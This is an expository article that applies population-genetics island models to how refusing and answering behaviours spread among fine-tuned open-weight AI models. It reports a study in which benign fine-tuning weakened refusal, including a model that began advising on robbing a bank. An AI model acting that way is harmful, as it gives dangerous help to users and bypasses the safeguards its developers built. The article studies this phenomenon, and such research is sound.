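# Migration and behavioural diversity among fine-tuned open-weight AI models

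## What is the island model, and how does it map onto communities of fine-tuned models?

The island model is a mathematical model of a population divided into groups that exchange some of their members. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced it in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931). Biologists use it to work out how long different versions of a gene can coexist before one replaces the rest, and how migration between groups affects that time.

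A similar question arises for AI models that users can download, retrain and pass on. The retrained versions can behave quite differently from one another, and copying between groups of users might keep many behaviours in circulation or let one spread everywhere. Nobody appears to have fitted the island model to records of these AI models. Its mathematics is well established, but its application to AI is still an analogy, and any community size or copying rate used in it is an assumption.

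### Open weights and derivatives

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can modify and share the weights as they like once they are released, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on extra data, usually to suit it to some task. The result is a derivative of the original, or base, model, which others can fine-tune in turn.

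Models fine-tuned from the same base can differ in traits their makers never meant to change. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five ordinary datasets, three times each, with only 1,600 training examples per run. They then gave every version 288 harmful requests. The original complied with 0.7%. The nine versions trained on general or coding instructions complied with 34% to 59%, while the six trained on mathematics word problems or medical questions stayed between 0.3% and 1.4%. When a user asks how to rob a bank, the original refuses, but a version trained on the instruction dataset Alpaca starts by recommending research into the bank's security, although nothing in Alpaca presents bank robbery as acceptable.

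In the terms of the island model, refusing and answering are two variants of one trait, as blue and brown are variants of eye colour. A model's behaviour defines its variant, not its training recipe. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with different random seeds, and changing only the seed shifted compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and a maximum of 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of base model and dataset, some seeds weakened refusal enough to meet the study's ten-point threshold and others did not. Knowing what data someone used is therefore not quite enough to tell which variant resulted. The threshold is a simplification, because a compliance rate can take any value and the simplest island model allows only two variants.

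### From islands to communities

Wright's island model has C islands with K individuals on each. Individuals breed at random within their own island. The National Academies' *Population-Structure Models* defines migrants as coming at random from each of the islands. Every pair of islands exchanges migrants at the same rate, so distance has no effect.

Wright's island model is only one of several possible arrangements. Memorial University's *Alternative Migration Models* contrasts it with a mainland–island model, in which migrants travel one way, from a large source to the islands, and changes in the source are ignored. Communities that all took their models from one big developer and sent nothing back would fit the mainland–island model, while those that borrow one another's fine-tunes are more like Wright's islands.

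| Population genetics | Fine-tuned models | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Allele, a version of a gene | Variant: a version of a model with a particular behavioural trait, such as refusing or answering a class of requests | x, its frequency |
| Individual carrying the gene | Copy: one adopted, running instance of a model | K in each community |
| Island, or deme | Community: users and developers who mostly choose among the models already used in their group | C in all |
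| Generation | The typical time in which a community replaces its copies with newly chosen ones | the unit of time |
| Migration | A community takes in copies from outside | m, the share of copies replaced each generation; M = Km, their number |
| Mutation | Someone fine-tunes a model into a different variant | absent from the simplest version |

According to a later introduction to *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, Wright argued that selection would leave a large undivided population stuck with a combination of genes that was better than similar combinations but not the best possible. He thought a species split into small groups would explore a wider range of combinations. Ronald Fisher, the other founder of this mathematics, replied that a changing environment keeps populations evolving even when they are undivided. It remains unclear whether Wright's mechanism operates in nature.

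Researchers kept using the mathematics after the dispute and have since applied it well outside biology. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) treats groups of speakers as linked demes and ways of speaking as the variants. The nearest precedent in AI is *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), which applies the mathematics of random gene loss to words and phrases that survive or disappear when a language model's output replaces part of its training text. However, the population in that paper consists of text rather than models.

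### Why count copies and not files

We can learn about competition from the frequencies of variants only if the variants compete for a limited number of places. Blythe and McKane give two examples from outside genetics in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*. When a tree in a forest dies, the offspring of another tree fills the gap, so a species gains a place only where a tree has died. In their account of language change, each utterance a speaker remembers displaces the memory of an earlier one.

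A model hub, a public website where developers store and share models, works differently because adding a file doesn't remove any others. If a thousand answering derivatives join a thousand refusing ones, all the refusing ones are still available. Running copies, however, do displace each other, at least roughly. A company with one customer-service assistant retires the old model when it installs a new one, and a group's shared server can hold only a few models in memory at a time.

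The two counts can differ widely. Perplexity made *R1 1776* by training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer on subjects that the original avoids. It is one stored model, but its page on the model hub Hugging Face showed 57,030 downloads in a month. The page also listed twelve quantizations, which are compressed versions of the same model. A count of files would include those twelve as separate entries, though they presumably behave much like the original. Counting downloads comes closer to counting adopted copies, but it is still a poor substitute because a download may sit unused on a disk or serve thousands of people.

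A fixed K is an idealisation, since real communities grow and shrink. Also, unlike a dead organism, a variant can be restored from a stored file after its last running copy has gone.

### One generation by hand

In an example with invented numbers, a community has K = 100 copies, of which 40 answer a certain class of requests and 60 refuse them.

Users choose first. Suppose they slightly prefer the answering variant, so that an answering copy leads to 1.1 times as many new adoptions as a refusing copy. The ratio of answering to refusing then moves from 40:60 to 44:60, and the chance that the next adopted copy is an answering one is 44/104, or 42.3%. This is selection, a systematic change in frequency that arises because one variant does better than another. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, defines relative fitness as the factor that multiplies the ratio of two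 types in each generation, and the strength of selection, s, as that factor minus one. Here s is 0.1. In the paper's example, dark beetles leave three offspring for every two that red beetles leave. From equal numbers, the ratio of red to dark falls to 2/3 after one generation and 4/9 after two, so s for the red beetles is −1/3. Most selection in nature is far weaker, with s around 0.01.

Preferences only set the odds, however. The community still makes 100 separate choices, and chance enters with each of them. Blythe and McKane describe the standard procedure as drawing from a bag: pick a ball at random, put a copy of it into the next generation, return the original to the bag, and repeat until the new generation is as large as the old one. If p is the chance of drawing an answering copy, the probability of ending with exactly n of them is

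(K choose n) · pⁿ · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁿ.

With p = 0.423, the expected number is 42.3 and the standard deviation is about 4.9, so anything from 37 to 47 would be unremarkable. If the draw comes out at 38, the variant that users prefer has become less common by chance.

Random change of this kind is called drift. On average it neither raises nor lowers the number of answering copies, so if users had no preference, the expected number would stay the same. But the changes do not cancel out, because each generation draws from the one before it and a chance loss becomes the new starting point. If no copies come in from outside, the number will eventually reach 0 or 100, and then either no copies answer or all of them do.

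The next step is migration. With m = 0.05, copies drawn at random from the communities as a whole, where 70% are the answering variant, replace M = 5 of this community's copies. On average, the five departing copies include 1.9 answering ones and the five arrivals include 3.5, so the community ends the generation with an expected 39.6 answering copies. Migration has moved it towards the overall average and, in this case, reversed some of the loss from drift. Running the steps in another order would change these figures slightly, but the difference becomes negligible when s and m are small.

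### The equation

For large K and small s and m, the three steps merge into a single equation. In the form used by Lombardo, Gambassi and Dall'Asta (2013), in *Nonmonotonic Effects of Migration in Subdivided Populations*, with the symbols changed to match the table, the frequency xᵢ of a variant in community i follows

dxᵢ/dt = S(xᵢ) + m(x̄ − xᵢ) + noise of variance xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/K,

where x̄ is the variant's average frequency over all C communities.

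S(xᵢ) stands for selection. If a variant has the same constant advantage s in every community, this term is s·xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). For the community above it gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, close to the gain of 2.3 in the hand calculation. The factor xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is there because preferences only have an effect when both variants are present. Other kinds of preference change S(xᵢ) but leave the rest of the equation as it is, which makes the model convenient for comparing kinds of selection. Lombardo and colleagues, for instance, study selection that helps a variant while it is rarer than some favoured frequency x* and hurts it once it is more common.

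The middle term is migration. It is positive in communities where the variant is rarer than average and negative where it is more common. In the worked example it comes to 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.38) = 0.016, the same 1.6 copies as before. (The average x̄ includes the receiving community itself, so the share of copies from outside is strictly m(C − 1)/C, but the difference from m is negligible when there are many communities.) The migration terms for all the communities sum to exactly zero, so migration alone moves variants around without making any of them more common overall. Any effect it has on which variants survive in the whole population must be indirect, through changes in the conditions under which selection and drift operate.

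The noise term is drift. When a variant makes up 50% of a community of 100 copies, its share typically changes by 5 percentage points at random in a generation. In a community of 10,000, the typical change is half a point. Drift therefore matters mainly in small communities, or over very long times in large ones.

Both selection and drift vanish when xᵢ is 0 or 1. A community in that state has reached local fixation, meaning one variant has replaced all others there. An isolated community stays fixed, but in a connected community, migration keeps reintroducing the lost variant as long as it survives somewhere else. The selection, drift and migration terms all vanish only when every community has fixed the same variant, which is called global fixation. Copying between communities cannot undo this, so someone would have to create the lost variant again or retrieve it from storage.

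A finite population whose communities exchange copies will always reach global fixation if nobody introduces new variants, because a large enough run of chance events will eventually occur. Selection that strongly favours coexistence only delays this. It is therefore more useful to ask how long diversity lasts, and for some parameter values it lasts so long that eventual fixation hardly matters.

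### Two measures of diversity

A common measure of diversity is the probability that two randomly drawn copies differ. If there are two variants and one has frequency x, this probability is 2x(1 − x), because either variant can be drawn first. It is highest, at 0.50, when the variants are equally common.

In a divided population the result depends on where the two copies come from. Take two communities of equal size, with the answering variant at 80% in one and at 20% in the other. Over both together it stands at 50%, so two copies drawn from the whole population differ with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. This is the total diversity. Two copies drawn from the same community differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, whichever community it is, and this is the within-community diversity. (If the communities gave different values, one would take the average.)

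The gap between the two numbers reflects how far the communities differ from each other. Geneticists express it as a share of total diversity and call it FST, or the fixation index:

FST = (0.50 − 0.32) / 0.50 = 0.36.

So 36% of the diversity lies between the communities and 64% inside them. Other mixtures of the same two variants give quite different values.

| Answering variant in the two communities | Total diversity | Within-community diversity | FST |
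|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |

Total diversity is the same in the first three rows, but the people in these communities would be in very different situations. At 100% and 0%, nobody meets the other variant in their own community, while at 50% and 50% everybody does.

Simulations by Lombardo and colleagues show how the amount of migration moves a population between these situations. They used eight communities of 100 individuals, with selection favouring whichever variant was rarer. One variant started at a frequency of 5% in half the communities and 95% in the other half. With M = 0.05 (one migrant per community every twenty generations), different communities fixed different variants, so within-community diversity was close to zero while total diversity persisted. With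 M = 50, the frequencies in all the communities converged, and within-community diversity almost equalled total diversity.

"Diversity is preserved" can therefore refer to either within-community or total diversity. A user who wants a choice of behaviours close at hand will care about the first, while someone who worries that a single flaw could end up in every running copy will care about the second. Migration can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose the communities at 80% and 20% copy from each other heavily until their mixtures are equal, while drift moves the shared frequency from 50% to 70%. Within-community diversity rises from 0.32 to 0.42, and total diversity falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

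## If no variant is preferred, does migration preserve diversity?

If users have no preference between variants, the selection term S(xᵢ) is zero and only drift and migration remain, which population geneticists call the neutral case. Migration keeps both variants available inside each community, but it shortens the time until one has replaced the other everywhere. Under complete isolation, every community loses a variant, but the population as a whole almost certainly keeps both.

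*Random copying in space* (Blythe, 2011) illustrates the neutral case with baby names, each copied at random from the names already in use. In this model, some names become far more common than others although none has an advantage, and the results match several features of name frequencies in the United States. A team copies in much the same way when it installs whatever AI model a neighbouring team is running, without comparing alternatives.

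### Which variant replaces the other

If the answering variant starts with 30% of all copies, its expected share stays at 30% in every later generation, because neither drift nor migration changes it. Every population ends up at either 0% or 100%, so the average can be 30% only if the answering variant takes over in 30% of cases. A variant's chance of global fixation therefore equals its starting share, regardless of the migration rate.

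Blythe reaches the same result in *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* by working backwards. Far enough back, all the copies in a population descend from a single copy. Since nobody was choosing by behaviour, the chance that this ancestor was a given variant equals that variant's share of the copies, so the chance that it was an answering copy is 30%.

Working backwards also shows when location matters. In the island model, the ancestor is equally likely to have been in any community. But if nine communities take copies from a tenth and send nothing back, the ancestor must have been in the tenth. A variant that makes up all the copies there at the start will therefore eventually replace the others, even though it is only 10% of the total. Blythe credits Takeo Maruyama (1970) and Montgomery Slatkin (1981) with the general result for populations in which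 the flows into and out of each community balance.

### How long both variants last

The same method gives FST if we trace the origins of two copies from one community back a generation at a time. In each generation, they have the same parent with probability 1/K, and one of them arrived from outside with probability about 2m. If they reach a common parent first, they are the same variant. If a migration comes first, their ancestors are in different communities and, with many communities, will take a long time to be in the same one again. The pair is then as likely to differ as two copies from different communities.

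The probability that migration comes first is 2m/(2m + 1/K), or 2M/(1 + 2M). Within-community diversity is that fraction of total diversity, so

FST = 1/(1 + 2M).

Genetics textbooks usually have a 4 where this formula has a 2, because an animal carries two copies of each gene and brings both when it migrates.

FST in turn determines how fast the whole population drifts. Drift stops in a community that has fixed one variant, so the more the communities differ from one another, the slower the overall frequency moves. Geneticists express this through the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of a well-mixed population that would drift equally fast. Cherry and Wakeley (2003), in *A diffusion approximation for selection and drift in a subdivided population*, showed that an island population behaves like a well-mixed one larger than itself. For many communities,

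Ne = CK/(1 − FST) = CK(1 + 1/(2M)).

Once Ne is known, a formula that Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta published in 1969 gives the average time to fixation. A variant that starts with share x and eventually reaches fixation takes an average of −2Ne(1 − x)ln(1 − x)/x generations to do so. If two variants start with equal shares, the average is 2·Ne·ln 2, or about 1.39 Ne, whichever one reaches fixation.

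Here are the results for 50 communities of 100 copies each, an invented example.

| Migrants per community per generation (M) | Share of copies replaced (m) | Within-community diversity, as a share of the total | Ne | Mean generations to global fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 17% | 30,000 | 41,600 |
| 1 | 1% | 67% | 7,500 | 10,400 |
| 10 | 10% | 95% | 5,250 | 7,300 |

A single well-mixed population of 5,000 copies would take about 6,900 generations to lose one of the two variants. Migration has most of its effect at low levels. Going from 0.1 migrants to 1 cuts the time by three quarters, while going from 1 to 10 cuts it by less than a third. Extra migration never makes the two variants last longer in the population as a whole.

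The initial arrangement of the variants hardly matters. Blythe compared populations where every community started with the same mixture to populations where each community started with only one variant. Fixation takes longer when the variants start out separated, but for M = 0.1 in this example the difference is only about 500 generations in 41,600.

The number of communities matters more. At very low migration, Blythe's calculation has C − 1 where the formula for Ne has C. This lowers Ne by 2% with 50 communities but halves it with two. The pattern of links can matter too. In *Random copying in space*, Blythe found that communities arranged in a ring, each copying only from its two neighbours, never behave like one well-mixed population, however many there are. But in networks of 40 or more communities, it was enough for each to have direct links to about a tenth of the others.

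### Complete isolation

As M approaches zero, the time to global fixation grows without limit, doubling each time migration halves. Lombardo and colleagues point out that having no migration is different from having very little. With M = 0, each community of 100 copies drifts independently and fixes one variant after 139 generations on average. The time until every community has fixed a variant grows only with the logarithm of the number of communities, and is about 500 generations for 50 communities.

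After that, nothing changes. From an even start, each community is equally likely to fix either variant, so the chance that all 50 fix the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, or about two in a million billion. Between 21 and 29 communities typically end up with the answering variant. Total diversity stays close to its maximum of 0.50, while within-community diversity is zero.

One migrant per community every ten generations is enough to make this arrangement temporary. Migrants bring back lost variants, and occasionally one of these takes over a community by chance. Over some 40,000 generations, these local takeovers leave all the communities with the same variant.

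### One migrant per generation

The formula for FST contains M but neither m nor K alone. Wright pointed this out in 1931, in a passage that Vucetich and Waite (2001) quote in *Migration and inbreeding*. He wrote that exchanging one individual every other generation is enough to hold a large population together, whatever the size of its groups. Conservation biologists turned the idea into the "one migrant per generation" rule for protecting small animal populations from inbreeding.

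One newcomer matters as much among 10,000 copies as among 100 because drift is weaker in the larger group. One migrant replaces 1% of a community of 100 and 0.01% of a community of 10,000, but the chance that two copies have the same parent also falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so the balance between migration and drift stays the same. Lowe and Allendorf (2010), in *What can genetics tell us about population connectivity?*, compare groups of 1,000 with 2.5% migration and groups of 50 with 50% migration. Both receive 25 migrants per generation and should differ equally from their neighbours. Experiments with training data have found a similar rule based on number rather than proportion.

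Lowe and Allendorf also warn against reading too much into the rule. One migrant per generation ensures that groups share the same variants over long periods, but some biologists have wrongly taken it to mean that the groups will have similar frequencies. A formula in Lombardo and colleagues' paper shows how far off that is. If x̄ is the overall frequency, the probability that a community has frequency x is proportional to

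x^(2Mx̄ − 1) · (1 − x)^(2M(1 − x̄) − 1).

With M = 1 and both variants equally common overall, both exponents are zero, so every frequency is equally likely. A community is as likely to have 5% answering copies as 50%. With M = 10, most communities lie between about 39% and 61%. With M = 0.1, one variant or the other makes up less than 1% of copies in nearly two thirds of communities. In a community of 100 copies, this means that variant has been lost.

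Real populations often need more than one migrant. The one-migrant rule assumes that every member has the same chance of being copied, but Vucetich and Waite found that real animal populations depart from this assumption so much that the number of migrants needed depends on group size. When a group's effective size is a tenth of its headcount, the number needed to meet a common conservation target doubles from 4 to 8 as the group grows from 9 to 60. If a community of 100 running models copied all new adoptions from a favoured ten, drift would be about as strong as in a community of ten, and offsetting it would take about ten times as many arrivals.

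Changes in population size have a similar effect. *Is one migrant per generation sufficient for the genetic management of fluctuating populations?* (Vucetich and Waite, 2000) found that about 60% of a sample of 44 animal populations fluctuated enough to need more than 10 immigrants per generation. *The One-Migrant-per-Generation Rule in Conservation and Management* (Mills and Allendorf, 1996) had already recommended between 1 and 10. Communities of AI users probably fluctuate a lot in size too, so M = 1 is better treated as a rough dividing line than as a target.

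### A steady supply of new variants

So far we have assumed that nobody creates new variants. In practice people keep fine-tuning models, and even a small supply of new behaviours changes the outcome. Let u be the chance that a newly adopted copy is a variant that has never existed before. If u is above zero, no variant stays fixed for ever, because new ones keep appearing and occasionally one spreads.

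Kimura worked out how much diversity this sustains in a well-mixed population. According to *Molecular Evolution Activities*, a history of the field, he gave the answer in a letter in July 1959, and James Crow was so struck by its simplicity that the two of them developed it into a joint paper in 1964. The reasoning is the same as for FST, with new variants in place of migrants. Going back a generation, two copies have a common parent with probability 1/Ne, and one of them is a new variant with probability 2u. They are therefore the same variant with probability 1/(1 + 2·Ne·u). The inverse of this,

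1 + 2·Ne·u,

is the effective number of variants, meaning the number of equally common variants that would give the same diversity.

With Ne = 5,000 and one new variant in every 10,000 adoptions, the effective number of variants is 1 + 2 × 5,000 × 0.0001 = 2. If new variants are ten times as frequent, it is 11. At the lower rate, someone introduces a new variant every two generations on average. Each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming the ancestor of all later copies, so one does so about once in 10,000 generations. Most new variants die out. Those that start as a single copy and die out last about 17 generations on average.

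Lists of the most popular variants change much faster than that. R. Alexander Bentley and colleagues proposed that y√u variants enter a list of the top y in each generation, regardless of population size, where u is the fraction of adoptions that are new variants. If u is 1%, a top-ten list would gain one new entry per generation. In *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, Evans (2011) found that the formula is a fair approximation when the whole population is replaced at once, but fails when individuals are replaced one at a time.

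Dividing the population changes where the diversity is. The same backward calculation gives these long-run values for the 50 communities of 100 copies, with one new variant per 10,000 adoptions.

| M | Within-community diversity | Total diversity | Effective number of variants overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.0 |

More migration again increases variety within each community and reduces it in the population as a whole, but variety now persists at both levels for as long as people keep making new variants.

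When new variants are very rare, within-community diversity hardly depends on migration. Maruyama (1971) proved a version of this for a single new gene variant. The total number of individuals carrying both the new variant and another version, added up over time until the new variant is fixed or lost, is the same for every geographical arrangement. Low migration leaves fewer communities mixed at any one time, but both variants survive longer in the population, and the two effects cancel. In the earlier table, 17% of 30,000 and 95% of 5,250 are both about 5,000, the actual number of copies.

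*The Effects of Genetic and Geographic Structure on Neutral Variation* (Charlesworth, Charlesworth and Barton, 2003) describes the general principle that the average time since two copies in the same community had a common ancestor does not depend on migration, as long as the flows between communities balance. With one new variant per million adoptions, within-community diversity in the example is about 1% at all three migration rates, while total diversity falls from 5.5% to 1.0% as M rises from 0.1 to 10. But the principle concerns average ages, so it does not carry over to diversity when new variants are common. At M = 0.1, most pairs have a very recent common ancestor and a few have an extremely old one, and each old pair counts as different only once, even if several new variants separate the two copies.

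The formula 1 + 2·Ne·u also assumes that every new variant differs from all earlier ones. If the only possible variants are refusing and answering, fine-tuning can restore whichever is missing but cannot raise the number of variants above two.

### From generations to years

The length of a generation is a guess. If communities replace their copies every month, the 50 communities would take about 600 years to reach global fixation at M = 10, nearly 900 at M = 1 and almost 3,500 at M = 0.1. With weekly replacement, they would take about 140, 200 and 800 years. A million copies in one well-mixed population would take about 1.4 million generations, or more than 26,000 years with weekly replacement. Only a small isolated group fixes a variant on a human timescale. A group of 100 copies takes 139 generations, which is under three years with weekly replacement and about twelve with monthly replacement.

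Linguists face the same difficulty. Blythe calculates that if a new usage takes a few days to become established in a small clique, drift would take several hundred years to spread it through a modestly sized society. But new dialects have formed within one or two human generations, so either speakers prefer some forms to others, or the pattern of contact between them makes drift much faster than in the island model.

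Both explanations could apply to AI models. Ne can be far smaller than the number of copies if most communities copy from the same few sources. *Population genetics on islands connected by an arbitrary network* (Constable and McKane, 2014) summarises a theorem by Thomas Nagylaki: under heavy migration, Ne is at most the total population size, and equals it only when migration is symmetric. But if copying were spread evenly over many large communities and one behaviour still replaced another within a few years, drift alone would be a very unlikely cause.

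Variant frequencies that fit the neutral model do not prove that users have no preference among the variants. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) points out that quite different ways of choosing can produce very similar patterns.

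## What if users prefer one variant everywhere, or different variants in different communities?

If users everywhere prefer the same variant, copying between communities makes it spread faster. Copying does not change the variant's chance of taking over, provided each community sends out as many copies as it takes in. If communities prefer different variants, moderate copying lets both persist in every community, but heavier copying usually lets one replace the other.

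### One preference shared by everyone

Suppose users in every community prefer the answering variant with s = 0.05, and someone introduces one answering copy into a population where all the others refuse. The copy will probably leave no descendants, because its first few adoptions depend mostly on luck. J. B. S. Haldane showed that the probability of such a variant taking over is about 2s, which here is 10%. If users had no preference, the probability in a population of 5,000 copies would be 1 in 5,000.

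If the preferred variant starts with a share x of N copies, its chance of taking over is

(1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

With N = 5,000, a variant that starts at 1% has a 63% chance of taking over even if s is only 0.01. Maruyama showed in 1970 that dividing the population leaves this chance unchanged, as long as migration does not change the variants' overall frequencies. N is then the total number of copies, CK. Separation slows drift, as in the neutral case, but it also weakens selection by the same factor. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (Abbara and Bitbol, 2023) describes these effects as a larger effective population size and a smaller effective s, whose product stays the same. In the earlier example of 50 communities of 100 copies with M = 0.1, selection and drift are both about a sixth as strong as in a well-mixed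 population.

Complete isolation is again a special case. If users have a very weak preference (s = 0.005) and all 50 communities start with equal shares of the two variants, each isolated community of 100 copies has only a 62% chance of fixing the preferred variant, so about 19 of the 50 end up with the less popular one. With any balanced migration, the 50 communities act as a single population of 5,000 copies, and the preferred variant is practically certain to take over everywhere.

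How long this takes does depend on migration. In one community of K copies, a successful new variant needs about 2·ln(Ks)/s generations to take over. It takes half that time to become common and the other half to displace the last copies of its rival. *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population* (2014) calculates how much later a second, linked community follows. In terms of m, the delay is about ln(s/m)/s generations. During that time, the variant builds up enough copies in the first community for one of its migrants to establish itself in the second.

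In two communities of 10,000 copies with s = 0.05, the preferred variant takes over in about 250 generations if m is close to s, and in about 375 with one migrant per generation. With weekly replacement, that is five to seven years. Drift alone would take about 40,000 generations.

When fewer than one copy migrates per generation, the time a variant takes to spread depends mainly on the wait for a copy that establishes it. Each arriving copy has a 10% chance of success, so if the first community sends one copy every hundred generations, the second will wait about a thousand generations on average. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, which compares a model with experiments on bacteria, likewise shows that the spread of a favoured mutant is almost deterministic when groups exchange members often and becomes more variable as exchanges become rare.

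### When some communities send more than they receive

Maruyama's result fails if whole communities disappear at random and others replace them. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, found that this increases drift and lowers a favoured variant's chance of fixation. The effect would be similar if groups of AI users disbanded and their models went out of use.

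It also fails when flows are unbalanced, meaning that some community's inflow differs from its outflow. Abbara and Bitbol model communities that grow, then shrink back to their usual size, K, while exchanging members. They prove that when exchange is frequent, every unbalanced pattern of links reduces the average chance that a favoured newcomer takes over. The proof assumes large communities and a small advantage that still exceeds 1/K.

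One of their cases is a hub that exchanges copies with C − 1 outer communities, which have no direct links to each other. Let α be the share of the hub's copies that come from any one outer community, divided by the share of that community's copies that come from the hub. A new copy in a randomly chosen community then takes over with probability

2s · [1 + (C − 1)α]² / (C · [1 + (C − 1)α²]).

With ten communities, s = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this chance is 3.3%, a third of what it is with balanced flows. It is 17% for a copy that starts in the hub and 1.7% for one that starts elsewhere. Copies from the hub overwrite most of what users in the outer communities choose, so those users' preferences have little effect and luck within the hub has more.

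*Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) describes an extreme case, a line of communities with rare and almost entirely one-way migration. If the preferred variant has already taken over one community, picked at random, its chance of spreading to all C communities falls to 1/C, the same as for a variant with no advantage, however strong the preference.

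Unbalanced flows can sometimes strengthen selection. When migration is very rare and the advantage is only about 1/K, a hub that takes in more than it sends out can slightly raise a favoured variant's chance of taking over. Fruet, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations*, found a larger effect under frequent migration when the strength of the preference varies between communities. In one arrangement, where a single community sends out copies at twice the rate of the others, overall selection is stronger than in a well-mixed population if the variant's advantage in that community is more than twice its advantage elsewhere. But for most combinations of links and preferences, unbalanced flows weaken selection.

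Weaker selection of this kind does little for diversity. When a preferred newcomer fails, the population simply keeps the variant it already had.

### A local preference against a large source

Diversity is more likely to last when communities prefer different variants. Users in one community may prefer a model that answers medical questions while users in another prefer one that refuses them, or a model tuned for one language may suit only the communities that speak it. Karlin, in *Classifications of Selection-Migration Structures and Conditions for a Protected Polymorphism*, calls this a mosaic pattern, because without migration each community would end up using only its favourite variant.

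The simplest case is the mainland–island model, with a single community whose users prefer the answering variant with strength s and a large source where every copy refuses. If we ignore drift, the frequency x of the answering variant follows

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) − m·x = x·[s(1 − x) − m].

When the variant is rare, 1 − x is close to 1, so the variant spreads only if s is greater than m. Its share then settles at x = 1 − m/s, where the bracket is zero. With s = 0.05 and m = 0.02, the answering variant makes up 60% of the community (58% if selection and migration are separate steps). At m = 0.04 its share is 20%, and at m = 0.05 or above it disappears.

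*Effects of Periodic Migration on Selection in Subdivided Populations* (Masoumi, Kaveh and Ejtehadi, 2026) traces this threshold to a 1930 paper by Haldane. As copying increases, diversity inside the community first rises and then falls to zero. With no copying, everyone there uses the answering variant. At m = s/2 the two variants are equally common, and at m = s only the source's variant remains.

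### Two communities with opposite preferences

Now suppose copies flow both ways between two large communities. Users in the first prefer the answering variant with strength s₁, users in the second prefer the refusing variant with strength s₂, and each community takes a share m of its copies from the other every generation. Both variants will last if each increases whenever it becomes rare. Biologists test for this with an invasion analysis, and Karlin calls a population where every variant is protected from loss in this way a protected polymorphism.

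Suppose answering copies are rare in both communities, with frequencies x₁ and x₂. In the second community they arrive at rate m·x₁. They disappear at rate (m + s₂)·x₂, partly because copies from the first community replace them and partly because users prefer the alternative. At the threshold between growth and decline, arrivals and losses balance, so

x₂ = x₁ · m/(m + s₂).

The first community loses a share m of its answering copies to migration, but it gets a fraction m/(m + s₂) of that loss back from the second. Its net loss is therefore m·s₂/(m + s₂) per answering copy. The variant can increase if s₁ is greater than this, which rearranges to

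1/s₁ − 1/s₂ < 1/m.

The condition for the refusing variant is the same with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. Both variants therefore persist if

|1/s₁ − 1/s₂| < 1/m.

If s₁ = 0.05 and s₂ = 0.10, the left side is 20 − 10 = 10, and the limit is m = 0.1. When m is above 0.1, the refusing variant takes over in both communities because its supporters have the stronger preference. The frequencies below come from solving the selection and migration equations for these two communities.

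| m | Answering variant in community 1 | Answering variant in community 2 | Within-community diversity | Total diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 67% | 13% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 37% | 13% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.08 | 14% | 6% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Total diversity falls with each row of the table, while within-community diversity rises and then collapses. At m = 0.05, the answering variant is already in the minority even among the users who prefer it.

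The net loss m·s₂/(m + s₂) never exceeds s₂, however large m becomes. A variant whose supporters have the stronger preference can therefore always increase when rare, and only the other variant is at risk of disappearing. If the two preferences are equally strong, both variants persist at any rate of copying, at least while s and m are small enough for these equations to hold.

Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, gives the condition in a more general form, in which the two communities can take in different shares, m₁ and m₂:

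|m₁/s₁ − m₂/s₂| < 1.

This means that less copying can destroy coexistence, as Karlin also found in larger networks. With the same preferences as before, if the first community takes in 10% and the second 15%, the left side is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and both variants persist. If the second community cuts its intake to 5%, the left side rises to 1.5 and the answering variant dies out. That variant had depended on some of its copies returning from the second community, which now takes in too few of them.

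With two communities, the variants' initial frequencies do not affect the outcome. Karlin and Campbell stated this in 1980 for the case where each individual carries one variant, as each model copy does, and Bürger corrects an error in their proof. Whether it also holds for more than two communities with arbitrary links is still an open question. Karlin found that small flows between communities always lead to one stable mixture, while the effects of larger flows are harder to predict.

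With any number of communities, a variant is safe if it would increase in at least one of them even if none of the copies arriving from outside carried it. When s and m are small, this means that s exceeds m in that community. If two variants each have such a community, both will last, whatever users prefer elsewhere. A variant can also survive without meeting this condition, as the answering variant does in the table above at m = 0.08 and s = 0.05.

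Copying may also come in waves, for example after a popular release. Masoumi and colleagues varied migration between two communities with opposite preferences while keeping its average rate fixed. Between waves, each community moved back towards its own favourite, so waves of migration generally had less effect than a steady flow. The difference was greatest when migration in the two directions peaked at different times. They used large fitness differences and ignored drift, so the size of the effect would not apply to weak preferences or small groups.

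### Complete mixing

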